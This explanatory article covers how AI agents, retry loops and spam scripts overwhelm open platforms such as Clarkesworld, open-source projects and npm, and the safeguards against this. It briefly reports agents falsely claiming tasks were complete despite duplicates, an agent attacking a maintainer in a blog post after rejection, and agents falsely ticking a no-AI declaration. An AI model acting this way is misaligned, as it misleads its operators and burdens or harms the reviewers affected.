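# How AI agents overwhelm open platforms with submissions

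## What happens when an AI agent submits to an open platform

An open platform is a service that accepts submissions from people it has not chosen in advance. Examples include the research-paper server arXiv (although it has capped submissions), public code repositories, programmes that collect reports of software faults, magazines that accept unsolicited stories, and newsrooms with a public email address. A submission is anything a stranger sends to such a service that needs someone's attention, such as a paper, a code change, a bug report or a message. A small group of people, often volunteers, reads the submissions, and the number they can decide on in a given time is the platform's review capacity.

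Some submissions to open platforms now come from AI agents. An agent is an AI model that runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, a software tool carries it out, and the model receives the result before choosing the next action. A chatbot produces text, and a person decides what to do with it. Every agent has an operator, the person or organisation that starts it and pays for it. *There's a 100% Chance AI Agents Are Already Ruining the Internet* (Koebler, 2026) traces the problem to the popularity earlier that year of Moltbot, software that people used to give AI models access to their email, phones and bank accounts.

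An agent and its operator can decide different parts of a submission. In August 2026 Koebler's outlet, 404 Media, received a long, rambling email from a sender that described itself as an agent called Kudzu, running on a laptop. According to the email and a blog post it linked to, the operator had told the agent to earn money and had spent $147.17 on computing, but the agent had earned nothing. By its account, the agent then read a 404 Media article, disagreed with it and wrote to the newsroom. If that account is true, the operator chose the goal and the agent chose the recipient. Recipients can't easily check this from an email, and someone has to read the email whether or not the account is true.

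### From the agent's decision to the reviewer's

An agent can submit to a platform through a web form or by email, as a person would, or through an API, an interface that lets software send requests to a service. The steps that follow are easiest to trace at Clarkesworld, an online science fiction magazine whose editor, Neil Clarke, has described its process in some detail. The magazine received 14,805 stories in 2025, an average of 1,233 a month (Clarke, 2026, *2025 Clarkesworld Submission Stats*). It refuses AI-written work, but an agent's story would still pass through the same stages as anyone else's.

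Suppose an operator tells an agent to earn money by selling short stories. The agent drafts a story, searches for magazines that pay, and submits it to one. Nothing in this process limits the agent to one submission. If it keeps no record of what it has sent, it may pick the same magazine again the next day, and the operator can start fifty copies with the same instruction.

The agent's tool then sends the story and any other details the form requires, and the platform's software returns a confirmation or an error. This response is the agent's only evidence of whether the submission went through. If the response is lost or the model misreads it, the agent may send the story again, leaving the platform with two submissions when the operator wanted one.

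Automated checks come next. They typically test the file format and length, look for duplicates and consult the sender's history. They are fast, so submissions seldom pile up here. Clarkesworld's form asks authors to declare that no AI tool helped with the story, but an agent can tick that box as easily as a person can. Clarke also wrote his own check, and he keeps its workings secret. In a May 2025 post, he explained that it sorts stories into an ordinary queue and a "suspicious" one but does not make the final decision on any story. He reads everything in the suspicious queue himself, because any story there might be a false alarm.

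Submissions awaiting a decision form a backlog, which grows each week by the number of arrivals minus the number of decisions. If reviewers can decide on 100 submissions a week and 120 arrive, 200 are waiting after ten weeks, and a new submission at the end of the queue waits two weeks for a decision. Platforms try to ease this with triage, quickly sorting submissions to decide which get a full review and in what order. At Clarkesworld, the sorting can delay a wrongly suspected author by anything from a few hours to a couple of weeks, depending on whether a surge of generated stories is under way.

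The last step is the decision, which is usually a rejection. Of the 14,805 stories in 2025, 179 (1.21%) reached the second round, where editors read each story several times. First readers therefore spend nearly all their effort on stories the magazine will reject, and every additional weak story adds to that effort. After a rejection, a human author may need weeks to produce something new, but an agent can treat the rejection as another result in its loop and submit a new version within minutes, unless the platform has banned the account.

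### Why a queue overflows

AI agents can lengthen a platform's review backlog in several ways. A faulty agent may keep sending the same item because it doesn't register that it has already succeeded or never can, a result that nobody wants, including its operator. A person may also instruct agents to submit as much as possible, believing that even a tiny chance of payment or publicity justifies another attempt. Useful work can also arrive too fast when many operators each send a sound contribution to the same few reviewers in the same week.

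Platforms need to treat volume and quality separately, because even correct submissions can overwhelm reviewers. Suppose a software project accepts security reports from the public, as the data-transfer tool curl has done, and its maintainers can check 100 a week. If 500 correct reports arrive in one week and the maintainers check them in order, they will reach the last one at the end of the fifth week, even if it describes the most dangerous flaw. Each report also lengthens the wait for anyone who submits one later.

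In remarks to CNN in 2023, reproduced in Slashdot's *Workers Complain AI is Actually Increasing the 'Intensity' of Their Work*, Clarke called the AI-generated stories submitted to Clarkesworld some of the worst his team had seen, but said the problem was more one of "volume, not quality". The submissions had almost doubled the team's workload. In a May 2025 post, he blamed the signal-to-noise ratio, meaning the share of submissions worth reading. The two explanations are compatible. A reader has to open a story to find out that it is hopeless, so one bad story takes little time, but several hundred take up hours the team would otherwise have spent finding good ones.

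### Effort as a limit on volume

For most of their history, open platforms did not need to ration submissions, because writing was hard. Bruce Schneier and Nathan E. Sanders argue in *AI-Generated Text and the Detection Arms Race* (Schneier on Security, 2026) that many institutions relied on this difficulty to keep volume down. They list newspapers' letters pages, courts, legislators' inboxes and academic journals among those that AI-generated text now inundates. The limit worked because the sender had to do the work first, such as spending days on a short story that an editor would then spend minutes on.

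The effort of writing was still a crude filter. It held back people who had something to say but wrote slowly or in a second language, while anyone with money could hire help. Schneier and Sanders see wider access to that help as a real benefit, and they expect it to bring more submissions.

Clarke (2023) wrote in *A Concerning Trend* that dubious submissions to Clarkesworld had been rising slowly since the early days of the pandemic. Almost all were plagiarism. At first people replaced the author's name on a published story. Later they ran the text through programs that reworded it, and one such submission from 2021 was a mangled version of a story from 1956. These cases were few and easy to spot. Then, towards the end of 2022, chatbots began to attract attention.

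Clarkesworld already paid for accepted stories before AI made submissions easier to produce. Black Gate's *Flood of AI-Written Fiction Shuts Down Clarkesworld Submissions* (2023) quotes a New York Times interview in which Clarke gave the magazine's rate as 12 cents a word, or $480 for a 4,000-word story. Websites and channels promoting "write for money" schemes were already steering their followers towards markets with high rates and no closing date. After asking other editors, Clarke found that such "always open" magazines suffered much more than those with limited submission periods or lower pay.

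By the middle of February 2023, 38% of that month's submissions to Clarkesworld had ended in a ban. On the morning of 20 February, more than 50 stories came in before noon, and Clarke closed submissions. The magazine normally received about 1,100 stories a month, or 39 a day in February. In the few weeks before the interview, it had received 700 legitimate stories and 500 machine-written ones. If those 1,200 arrived over the twenty days up to the closure, the daily rate was 60, about one and a half times the usual figure. The legitimate stories alone came to 35 a day, close to normal, so the machine-written ones added to an ordinary month's work.

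As far as the editors of Clarkesworld could tell, many people who sent in AI-written submissions had pasted the magazine's guidelines into a chatbot and submitted whatever came out. No agents were involved, as far as the accounts show, so a person still had to copy the text, fill in the form and submit it each time. Clarkesworld is therefore a precedent for what happens when writing takes little effort, but agents also reduce the effort of submitting.

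The magazine reopened in March 2023 with the two-queue process, which Clarke describes as a pressure valve. It keeps generated stories away from the first readers, and he says it has gotten the magazine through surges significantly worse than the one that shut it down. By May 2025 he had banned thousands of people. The process does not save time overall and creates substantial extra work for Clarke, which he accepts to keep the magazine open to unknown writers. Few editors could easily copy this process, since he also develops the magazine's submission software and has had to keep adjusting the check as the patterns change.

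Generated stories have kept coming. The 2025 total, which excludes generated stories that led to bans, was about 130 stories a month higher than the previous year's. The number of suspicious stories rose by about the same amount, which suggests that almost all the growth came from work that Clarke suspected of AI assistance. None of that work had a chance of reaching the second round. The early waves were wholly generated and came from outside the United States, but partly generated stories are now increasingly common, and the United States has become the main source of slop, the usual word for AI-generated material that people submit without adequate checking. In an interview for Kyunghyang Shinmun's *AI 시대 문학을 보는 두 시선*, published in March 2026, Clarke also reported more AI-made stories that people had reworked by hand, and compared his position to reading email without a spam filter. His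 method of separating human from machine writing has worked so far, but Schneier and Sanders doubt that anyone can say how long it will continue to. *How Clarkesworld Magazine has endured for two decades* (Liptak, 2026) marked the magazine's twentieth anniversary in October 2026, when it had published 241 issues and was still using its submission form.

Academic publishing has a similar problem, though the reward is publication. *More Versus Better* (2026), an analysis of submissions to the journal Organization Science, attributes a strain on its volunteer editors and reviewers to language models combined with the pressure on academics to publish. The journal rejects most of the low-quality AI-augmented papers, many of them at a deputy editor's first screening, but screening them is still a substantial burden.

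### Agents that submit and crawlers that read

Much of the automated activity on the web never reaches a reviewer. A crawler is a program that fetches pages, for instance to build a search index, collect training data for an AI model or answer a user's question. It can burden a site's servers and reduce a publisher's advertising income, since crawlers do not click on advertisements, but it submits nothing for a person to judge. The Decoder's *Cloudflare CEO says the web's future is "pay to crawl"* reports that Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, treats "bot", "crawler" and "agent" as words for the same thing. This may be reasonable for a company that carries traffic, but for a magazine editor, a program that reads the guidelines is very different from one that sends in a story.

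The most widely repeated figure on the subject comes from Prince's company, Cloudflare. Sibnet's *Боты обогнали людей по объему интернет-трафика* (2026) reports that bots sent 57.4% of the requests for web content that Cloudflare recorded between 29 May and 4 June 2026, putting them ahead of humans for the first time. The figure is rough even as a measure of traffic. It covers only sites that Cloudflare handles, and Prince has called the data a little messy. Avani Wildani, formerly the company's head of AI research, told Ma and Wong in *Bots outnumber humans online* that the industry constantly struggles to tell bot traffic from human traffic.

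Cloudflare's bot traffic figure is not a useful measure of submissions because it counts requests, and an automated service can make many requests without submitting anything. InfoCom's *Η Cloudflare βλέπει τα bots να περνούν μπροστά από τους ανθρώπους online* (2026) gives the example of a shopper who might visit five websites before a purchase, where an AI service might examine 5,000. That one purchase would generate at least ten times as many requests as there were machine-written stories in the surge that led Clarkesworld to close submissions, yet nothing would have been submitted.

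## How a retry loop turns one task into thousands of requests

Networks drop messages and servers go down, so most software that sends requests is built to try again. A retry loop repeats the same action after a failed attempt. It causes problems when several parts of a program each retry independently, or when the sender doesn't detect that an earlier attempt worked. Most of the extra requests use only server time, but they also create work for reviewers when the platform stores them as separate submissions.

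### Retries in ordinary software

A program that submits something usually has several layers, each calling the one below. When an agent uploads a paper, the model calls a tool, the tool calls upload software, and the upload software sends the request. Each layer may have its own retry rule, written by a different developer.

Suppose each of the three layers makes up to four attempts before it reports a failure. The upload software sends four requests, then reports a failure. The tool calls it three more times, bringing the total to 16 requests. The model then calls the tool three more times, bringing the total to 64. In general, if each of k layers makes up to r attempts, the lowest service can receive up to r^k requests for one task. Five layers of four attempts each could produce 1,024 requests.

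The total reaches that maximum only when the service is failing badly. If each request fails independently with probability p, three layers of four attempts send (1 − p^64)/(1 − p) requests on average. The average is 1.1 requests per task when 10% of requests fail, 2 when half fail, 10 when 90% fail and 64 when all of them do. The extra load therefore arrives when the service can least handle it. If only one layer retries, the maximum is four requests per task.

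The wait between attempts matters as much as the number of attempts. During an hour-long outage, a program that retries every second makes 3,600 attempts. Backoff means waiting longer after each failure, for example by doubling the wait from one second to two, then four, up to a cap. With a cap of 300 seconds, the first nine waits, from 1 to 256 seconds, take 511 seconds in total. The rest of the hour fits ten waits of 300 seconds, so the program retries 19 times instead of 3,600.

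Doubling the wait between retries doesn't prevent surges if every agent follows the same schedule. If an outage cuts off 1,000 agents at the same moment, they will all retry at the same moments too. Programmers avoid this by adding a random delay. If each agent picks a random point in a 300-second window, the service receives three or four requests a second instead of 1,000 at once.

Backoff slows a retry loop but doesn't end it. Once the delay between retries reaches the 300-second cap, a program whose request can never succeed will still send 12 requests an hour, or 288 a day, until something else stops it.

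### When the confirmation never arrives

Lost confirmations are a bigger problem for open platforms than requests that fail outright, which leave reviewers nothing to read. If a platform receives a story but the confirmation is lost, the agent can't tell whether the story arrived. It may then resend the story rather than risk losing it, which creates a duplicate.

Suppose the platform stores every attempt, each confirmation goes missing with probability q, and the agent retries until it receives one. The platform ends up with one copy with probability 1 − q, two copies with probability q(1 − q), and so on, for an average of 1/(1 − q) copies. That average is 1.1 copies if one confirmation in ten goes missing, and 10 copies if nine in ten do.

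When q equals 1, the average has no limit. This can happen without any network fault if the platform sends its confirmations to an email address that the agent can't read, or shows them in a pop-up window that the agent's tool doesn't capture. At one attempt a second, such an agent would submit 3,600 copies in an hour, compared with 20 under the backoff schedule above.

An idempotency key is an identifier attached to a request so that retries don't create duplicate submissions. When an agent submits a story, its software creates a random key and sends it with every attempt. The platform stores the key with the story. If another request arrives with the same key, the platform creates nothing new and returns the original confirmation. This works only if the platform accepts keys and the agent reuses the right one.

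In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) tested how agents cope with missing confirmations on six simulated services, including social media, email, support tickets and billing. Li injected faults, such as a timeout on a request that had gone through, and kept a hidden ledger of every action that took effect. The experiment covered 25,930 runs with nine recent models.

When the confirmation went missing but the agent could immediately look up whether its action had worked, the most capable models created a duplicate in only 0.5% of runs, compared with 18% for weaker models. The instructions told the agents to do everything exactly once, and without that sentence the weaker and faster models created duplicates markedly more often. Software can also enforce the check. In *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026), a wrapper that checked the outside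 service's actual state before allowing a retry significantly reduced duplicates in every setting tested.

Checking for the post before retrying doesn't prevent a duplicate if the original request is still on its way. The agent gets no answer, searches for its post and finds nothing. It would also find nothing if the request had been lost, so it can only be sure of completing the task by sending the post again. When the delayed request arrives too, there are two posts. The same capable models created duplicates in 56% of Li's runs with a delayed request, and in 74% of runs in which the network delivered a request twice.

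Li also proves that no policy of checking and resending can rule out duplicates unless the sender knows the longest possible delay. A moderated platform could cause duplicates in normal operation. If it hides submissions until a moderator approves them, an agent that checks the public page may not find its post for days and may resend it.

When Li let every action that created or changed something accept a key, the agents attached one in 98% of runs, and the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. Before that change, only one of the simulated social networks accepted keys, another had no way to list earlier posts, and email accepted no keys. Li injected the faults deliberately, so these percentages don't show how often agents create duplicates in ordinary use. The results suggest that a better model can't make up for a platform that offers neither a key nor a reliable way to look up earlier submissions.

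Li also found that layers can interfere with each other. When software beneath the model retried without the model seeing it, the share of runs that completed every action exactly once fell from 72% to 50%. The agents seldom noticed their duplicates, and in 90% of the runs that produced one, the agent reported that it had completed the task.

An agent can have a valid key and still choose the wrong one. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) gave models a valid key and an extra one, and varied how the extra key was described. GPT-5.6 Luna reused the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when the extra one was an "alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when it was a "candidate recovery key". Two other GPT-5.6 models chose correctly all 40 times. The tasks were synthetic, but the result is a reason to let ordinary software handle the keys. Li tested a version of this in which a guard attached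 the keys automatically and every action accepted them, and 99% of runs completed every action exactly once.

### What a language model adds

A conventional program usually repeats the same request word for word, which makes its duplicates easy to find. A platform can compute a hash, a short fingerprint of the text, for each submission and discard any whose hash it already has. A language model may reword its bug report or cover letter before each attempt, and changing a single comma changes the hash. A filter that compares meaning could catch the reworded copies, but it could also flag reports from two people who found the same bug independently.

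Rewording can also defeat idempotency keys. Li's simulated billing service followed the rules of the payment company Stripe, which returns an error when a key is reused with different details. Under those rules, an agent that rewrites its submission but keeps the old key would get an error, which it may treat as a reason to try again. If it creates a new key, the platform will accept the rewritten version as a new submission.

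Models can also treat a permanent error as a temporary one. Web servers return numbered codes that help a program decide whether to retry. Code 503 means the service is temporarily unavailable, while code 400 means something is wrong with the request. Conventional software can follow a fixed rule for each code, but a model chooses its next step based on the error message, so "submissions are closed" might lead it to change the file format, pick another category or simply try again. This flexibility is useful when a platform has renamed a field on its form, because the agent can correct the request, but when submissions are closed, each variation is another request that can't succeed.

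An agent may also lose the record of what it has already done. A model can take in only a limited amount of text, so agent software trims older material from long tasks. If it trims a confirmation, the agent is in the same position as if the network had lost it. *RADAgent* (2026), a paper on agents that run genetic-sequencing analyses, reports that its software trimmed text 24 times across 267 recorded runs, removing about 194,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process). The paper does not link this trimming to repeated actions.

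The same system had trouble detecting when a task was finished. Its open-source model repeated tool calls until the surrounding software detected the repetition and instructed it to write a summary. This intervention fired 14 times in six sessions and ended the loop 12 times. The other two loops ran until they hit the call limit. The loops occurred in steps that the model controlled, while simple steps with a fixed procedure never repeated a call.

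Two agents can also keep each other busy without any error if each replies to every message the other sends. Galileo Research (2026) lists a conversation loop between two agents as one of ten vulnerabilities in its summary of a fourteen-day study in which twenty AI researchers interacted with a group of agents. On a public discussion page, such a loop would leave a growing thread for someone to read or delete, and a retry limit wouldn't stop it because neither agent would be retrying anything.

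### Repairs that never finish

Agents that fix code face a harder version of the same problem, because "no bugs left" is difficult to verify. In *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It*, Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon (2026) repeatedly asked two models to find and fix bugs in a program, feeding each result back in. The programs were short C++ entries to programming contests, 40 for each of 20 problems. Some were correct and others were not, which the researchers determined using hidden tests. The models saw only the current version of the program, without test results or a record of earlier changes.

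The researchers measured how often one round made an incorrect program correct (the repair rate) and how often it made a correct program incorrect (the damage rate). A program that starts out correct can count toward both rates, since a later round may repair damage from an earlier one. The table shows the results when the models always chose their most likely next word.

| Model and editing method | Started correct: repair rate | Started correct: damage rate | Started incorrect: repair rate | Started incorrect: damage rate |
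|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one edit per round | 6.2% | 29.3% | 2.3% | 26.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, whole program rewritten | 4.0% | 16.5% | 10.1% | 7.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one edit per round | 4.1% | 42.4% | 0.4% | 44.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, whole program rewritten | 1.6% | 9.9% | 1.9% | 6.3% |

Damage was more likely than repair in every pairing except the one in which Gemini rewrote whole programs that started out incorrect. When the researchers added some randomness to the models' word selection, most of the rates fell, but damage remained more likely than repair throughout.

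The two rates have different bases, so a damage rate ten times the repair rate does not mean ten programs broken for each one fixed. If both rates stayed constant, the share of time a program spent in the correct state would, in the long run, equal the repair rate divided by the sum of the two rates. For the top row, with programs that started out correct, that is 6.2/(6.2 + 29.3), or about 17%. This is only a rough guide, since many runs stopped changing before they could settle at that share.

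Other runs never stopped. In one, Gemini flagged a formula for the length of a piece of text as wrong and changed "l − k + 1" to "l − k". In the next round it flagged the new version as wrong and changed it back. Without a record of earlier rounds, nothing could break the cycle. Some cycles alternated between a correct and an incorrect program, and they were much more common when the model made one edit at a time. If an agent in such a cycle sent each edit to a public code repository, the maintainers would receive an endless series of changes, each with a plausible explanation.

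The experiment is a harsh test of two small models. Developers often give coding agents tests to run, and the researchers call for work on larger models and clearer goals. They also cite an experiment by Peitek and colleagues in which repeated requests to make code more readable settled within a few rounds. Pipeline Mag's *The Repair Loop Has No Brakes* (2026), an article labelled as AI-generated, reports that all seven models improved in a study by Johin Johny Arimbur that gave them the actual error after each failed attempt, for up to five attempts. Operators should therefore give the agent an outside check that can signal when to stop.

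### An accounting agent's $50,000 hour

Without any attacker involved, an accounting agent went into a runaway loop and made more than 15,000 API calls in less than an hour, according to Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026), which cites the latest report on AI risk from Google's security company Mandiant. The calls cost about $50,000, and the loop disrupted live business transactions.

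Churchill (2026), in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, gives a fuller version and attributes the details to the same report. In this version, a global financial-services company used the agent to sort out anomalies in its ledger. The agent came across a corrupted empty value, the tool that should have formatted the record failed, and the agent kept trying to force a correction. It could also read and change the company's billing databases directly. Help Net Security's account includes none of this, so the cause is less certain than the totals.

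The agent averaged more than four calls a second, at about $3.33 a call. If it made them one after another, each would have to finish in less than a quarter of a second, which is very fast for a call at that price. So many of the calls probably ran at the same time, which would fit a loop that kept starting new branches.

This agent worked on a company's internal records, so no outside reviewer had to deal with the results. But 15,000 is slightly more than the number of stories Clarkesworld received in all of 2025. An agent running at that speed against a submission form could add a year's worth of submissions to the queue in an hour if the platform stored each attempt.

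Most documented loops are known from the operator's bill. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, a security company's collection of incidents, lists runaway API bills and infinite-loop cloud charges under financial harm, although it gives the number of such cases as 19 in the text and 10 in the chart. Cognizant's *The fastest way to scale AI agents* (2026) reports a survey of managers responsible for cloud spending in the United States, Britain and India. Of the organisations surveyed, 97% had seen an agent session exceed its expected cost or activity, and 36% had seen one materially affect their budget or operations. The 97% includes overruns of any size, and Cognizant has an interest in the subject because it sells AI services to businesses.

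Bills are a poor way to find the loops that matter to open platforms. An agent that resubmits a short form may cost its operator a fraction of a cent per attempt, so the operator has little reason to notice, while the recipient does the extra work. Large bills can also come from thieves using stolen access keys, so they don't prove that there was a loop. *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes a case in which a thief's calls cost the victim nearly a million dollars in under eight hours. Of the loops and duplicates described so far, those in Li's simulation most resemble the open-platform problem because they include social media posts and emails.

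### Limits inside the agent, and what they miss

The simplest safeguard is a cap on the number of steps an agent can take. Several popular toolkits for building agents include one, but developers don't always use it properly. In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) scanned the code of 6,549 agent projects for loops that could keep making costly calls without an effective limit. Their tool flagged 74 loops, and a manual review confirmed 68 of them across 47 projects.

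That is fewer than 1% of the projects, but the scan could find only loops visible in the code, so it would miss an agent that keeps working without making progress. It also shows only that a loop is possible, not that anyone has triggered it.

In one confirmed case, code in a project called bisheng kept calling a model for as long as the model asked to use a tool. Each time the model requested a web search, the code added the exchange to the conversation and sent the longer conversation back. The code had an instruction to break out of a loop, but it applied only to a smaller loop inside the main one. Whether the main loop ended depended entirely on the model's output.

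A step cap counts an agent's steps but not the retries made in lower layers. If an agent is limited to 50 steps, and each step passes through two lower layers that make up to four attempts each, the agent could send 800 requests (50 × 4 × 4) without exceeding its limit. If a scheduler restarts the agent after each failure, the count starts again from zero. A low cap also cuts off long tasks that are going well.

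*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes two more precise checks. One takes a fingerprint of each tool call and its inputs, and stops the agent when the same fingerprint recurs within a set number of steps. This catches exact repeats, but it misses reworded submissions and can stop an agent that is only checking whether a review has finished. The other check intervenes when the agent's state has not changed for several steps. Duplicate submissions can get past it because each one returns a new reference number, which looks like progress.

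A spending ceiling stops a loop at a set cost only if the account doesn't automatically buy more credit. Mint's *This CEO's AI agent burned $1,000 while he was having dinner* reports that Branden Jenkins, head of the software company Maxio, was out at dinner when he discovered what a weekend coding session had cost him. His account bought another $1,000 of credit whenever the balance ran out. The March edition of Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026) recommends alerts for sudden changes in token use, but an alert doesn't stop a loop until someone acts on it. At the accounting agent's speed, a ten-minute delay in responding would have allowed another 2,500 calls, costing about $8,300. Churchill argues for software that checks the budget before each paid action and blocks any action that would exceed it.

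Even a strict limit on the operator's spending may do little to limit the number of submissions. The security organisation OWASP, in figures reported in SC Media's *Simulation highlights OWASP LLM Top 10 risk of unbounded consumption*, gives an example in which an agent's first turn costs about $0.001 and its hundredth about $0.50, because the model has to reread a growing conversation each time. If the cost rises steadily, those 100 turns cost about $25 in total. If the agent instead started a new conversation for each attempt, each turn would still cost about $0.001, and $25 would cover 25,000 turns. That agent would also be more likely to repeat itself, because it would have no memory of its earlier attempts.

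A circuit breaker is software that cuts off further calls when it detects a fault, usually a run of failures. The security company Forcepoint simulated a research agent that read a source rigged to keep suggesting new topics. Without limits, the agent made 500 tool calls at a simulated cost of $10. With a call budget, a limit on how far it could follow new topics and a circuit breaker, it made one call. The comparison doesn't show which of the three limits reduced the number of calls, and the researchers chose the figure of 500. Forcepoint had not seen this kind of attack outside a simulation. In Cognizant's survey, only 32% of organisations had safeguards that automatically stop an agent stuck in a loop, the lowest figure for any safeguard in the survey.

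A circuit breaker that counts failures would not help when the platform accepts every copy but the agent doesn't notice, because the tool may report each call as a success. A limit on submissions per task would work better. Software outside the model would have to keep the count across restarts. An operator who wants to submit one story can set the limit at one, but for an agent told to report every bug it finds, the operator has to guess the right number in advance.

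## Deliberate spam and what agents change about its economics

The operator of an agent stuck in a retry loop usually wants it to stop. A spammer wants the submissions to continue as long as the occasional success pays for all the failures. Let p be the chance that a submission succeeds, v the value of a success to the sender, and c the cost of one attempt. Each attempt brings in p × v on average, so it pays to keep submitting whenever

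p × v > c

Suppose an attempt costs $0.50 and a success pays $500. One success in a thousand attempts breaks even, because 0.001 × $500 is $0.50. At two in a thousand, 10,000 attempts would cost $5,000 and bring in about $10,000. If a person spent two hours on each attempt, at $20 an hour, each attempt would cost $40, and they would need 80 successes in a thousand to break even.

These are averages, and a sender can be unlucky. If each attempt has a one in a thousand chance of success, there is a 37% chance that 1,000 attempts will all fail. Few people would risk $40,000 worth of their own labour on those odds, but more would risk $500.

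The condition leaves out the reviewer's cost, r. If those 10,000 submissions take ten minutes each to assess, they use up 1,667 hours, most of a year's full-time work, and the sender still makes $5,000. The sender's profit would be the same if each review took ten hours. A sender who also had to pay r would submit only when p × v exceeded c + r. With r at $5 (ten minutes at $30 an hour), the break-even rate would rise from one success in a thousand to 11 in a thousand. A deposit that senders lose on rejection is one way to shift some of the reviewer's cost to them.

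Security reports take much longer than ten minutes. In Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software*, Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation says each one takes two to eight hours of a maintainer's unbudgeted time. He estimates that popular projects used to get two or three reports a week, and says some now get hundreds at once. At $0.50 each, 200 reports would cost their sender $100 and take maintainers between 400 and 1,600 hours. The curl project instead tried to reduce v by ending payments for reports.

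Senders decide based on their own estimate of p, which may be far too high, as it seems to be for people who send generated stories to Clarkesworld. A sender who overestimates p soon runs out of money or patience at $40 an attempt, but can keep going for a long time at $0.50.

### How agents alter the calculation

Agents reduce the cost of spam attempts that used to need a person to find a suitable project, read its rules and write something relevant. Bulk mail still has a lower c, because a mailer could already send the same text to thousands of addresses for almost nothing, and calling an AI model costs more than that.

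Text tailored to one recipient gets past filters that look for exact copies, and it is more likely to convince the reader. If tailoring raises c from $0.01 to $0.50, it pays as long as p × v rises by more than $0.49. Tailoring also raises r, because a reviewer has to read further into a plausible report before finding that it's wrong.

A maintainer can test a doubtful report by asking the sender a question. Robinson told Axios that many people who submit reports now don't know enough to answer. An agent can answer for them with little effort on their part, which leaves the maintainer another message to assess. Rejecting a submission may not end the exchange either. Scott Shambaugh, who maintains the plotting library Matplotlib, turned down an agent's contribution because the project wasn't accepting work from agents. According to Axios, the agent allegedly responded with a blog post that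 accused him of "ego and insecurity", then apologised the next day.

One operator can also run many accounts, which weakens the threat of a ban. If one attempt in ten leads to a ban and the account is worth $200 to its owner, bans add $20 to the expected cost of each attempt. If the account can be replaced for $1, they add only ten cents. Spammers have long created spare accounts, but keeping each one active, with its own writing style and conversations, used to take a person's time.

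### Platform rewards: the tea.xyz packages

Some of the largest floods of submissions needed no AI model. npm is the public registry from which JavaScript programmers download packages, or reusable pieces of code. In February 2024 the company tea began trialling a scheme to reward open-source developers with its own cryptocurrency, TEA. *What happened to tea* (2026) explains that the reward for a package rose with the number of other packages that depended on it. Developers claimed their rewards by adding a file, tea.yaml, containing a cryptocurrency wallet address.

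Registering a package name was free, and declaring that one package depended on another took a single line. A thousand empty packages that depended on one another could therefore earn more than one useful package could. Tea said it watched for sudden changes in a package's dependents. Wyss, De Carli and Davidson (2025) wrote in *Spilling the Tea* that it was unclear how well this would work against someone who published gradually.

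Wyss and her co-authors examined a March 2025 copy of the whole registry, which held about 3.9 million packages. They classed a package as likely spam if it dated from 2024 or later, had no more than 350 downloads a week (a number that bots alone can produce), and either contained a tea.yaml file or depended on other spam packages. This filter flagged 207,101 packages from 5,442 accounts, including 98.6% of the packages registered to claim tokens. It could also flag a legitimate new package that nobody had discovered yet, so the total is best read as an upper estimate.

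Wyss and colleagues found that 88.3% of the likely spam came from groups of accounts whose packages depended on one another. One group of six accounts had published 7,225 packages, and another of 157 had published 38,064.

In November 2025 several security companies reported packages with randomly generated names, many of which combined Indonesian first names and foods. Their counts differ widely. Polkovnychenko (2025), in *Big Red*, found about 80,000 packages from 18 accounts, while OpenSourceMalware's *IndonesianFoods Worm Publishes 86,000+ Malicious NPM Packages* lists more than 86,500 from 60 accounts. Sonatype's *Unprecedented Automation* counts more than 100,000, and AWS's *Amazon Inspector detects over 150,000 malicious packages linked to token farming campaign* covers a search that ended on 12 November.

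Snyk's *Automated Package-Publication Incident IndonesianFoods in the NPM Ecosystem* (2025) puts the number of copies at only 4,000 to 5,000, and attributes the larger totals to counting several versions of the same package. That is hard to reconcile with the clean-up, which had removed up to 150,000 packages from the registry by 14 November, according to Burckhardt's *Another Round of TEA Protocol Spam Floods npm* (2025). OpenSourceMalware's total may be too low, because nine of the accounts it lists have exactly 5,250 packages each, which looks more like a limit in the data than nine identical campaigns.

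Some of these reports call the campaign a worm, a program that spreads by itself. Burckhardt disagrees, because someone had to start the publishing script by hand, and the packages he traced came from about a dozen accounts created for the purpose. Once started, the script published a package under a new name, paused, and repeated the process. OpenSourceMalware reports that it published one every seven seconds, or about 12,300 a day. According to Assured (2025), the security company Endor Labs estimated 12 a minute, or about 17,000 a day. At those rates, a single copy of the script could publish 150,000 packages in nine to twelve days.

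The evidence for a financial motive is good but incomplete. Packages carried wallet addresses, and OpenSourceMalware found at least one whose description recorded token earnings. Polkovnychenko also thinks the aim was probably to earn rewards, but lists other possibilities, including a test of mass publishing and a rehearsal for distributing malware.

For the farmers, v turned out to be small. In November 2025, Tea halted rewards for the affected period. The token began trading on 4 June 2026 and lost 75% of its value in the first official hour. A week later, the entire supply of 100 billion tokens was worth roughly $7 million, according to *What happened to tea*. Many farmers may have earned nothing, but c was so low that even a faint hope of payment made publishing worthwhile.

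The registries and everyone who copies or scans their contents had to deal with the clean-up. Sonatype described registry maintainers and security researchers as overwhelmed. The packages themselves were harmless, but Burckhardt wrote that they made real malware harder to spot. Early in the trial, maintainers of other projects also had to deal with pull requests (proposed code changes that a maintainer accepts or rejects) from people trying to add tea.yaml files to projects they didn't own.

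None of these investigations describes an AI agent. Tea's formula counted links between packages, so the farmers didn't have to convince anyone that their packages were useful, and a crude script was enough. Using such a simple script also made the packages easier to detect. Wyss and colleagues found that only 2.68% of likely spam packages had a unique arrangement of files, compared with 73.64% of likely legitimate ones. An agent that wrote a different small program each time would cost more per package but leave fewer repeated patterns.

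### Advertising: the AutoBait sites

Advertising fraud needs visitors, so its operators have a reason to pay for text and images that hold attention. Nagornov, Geles and Bader (2026), in *DV Exclusive*, describe AutoBait, their name for a network of more than 200 websites. All three work for DoubleVerify, which helps advertisers avoid fraudulent sites. Each site in the network looked like an independent lifestyle blog, but all carried the same AI-generated slideshows. The operators had left their instructions to the AI models in code that any visitor could read.

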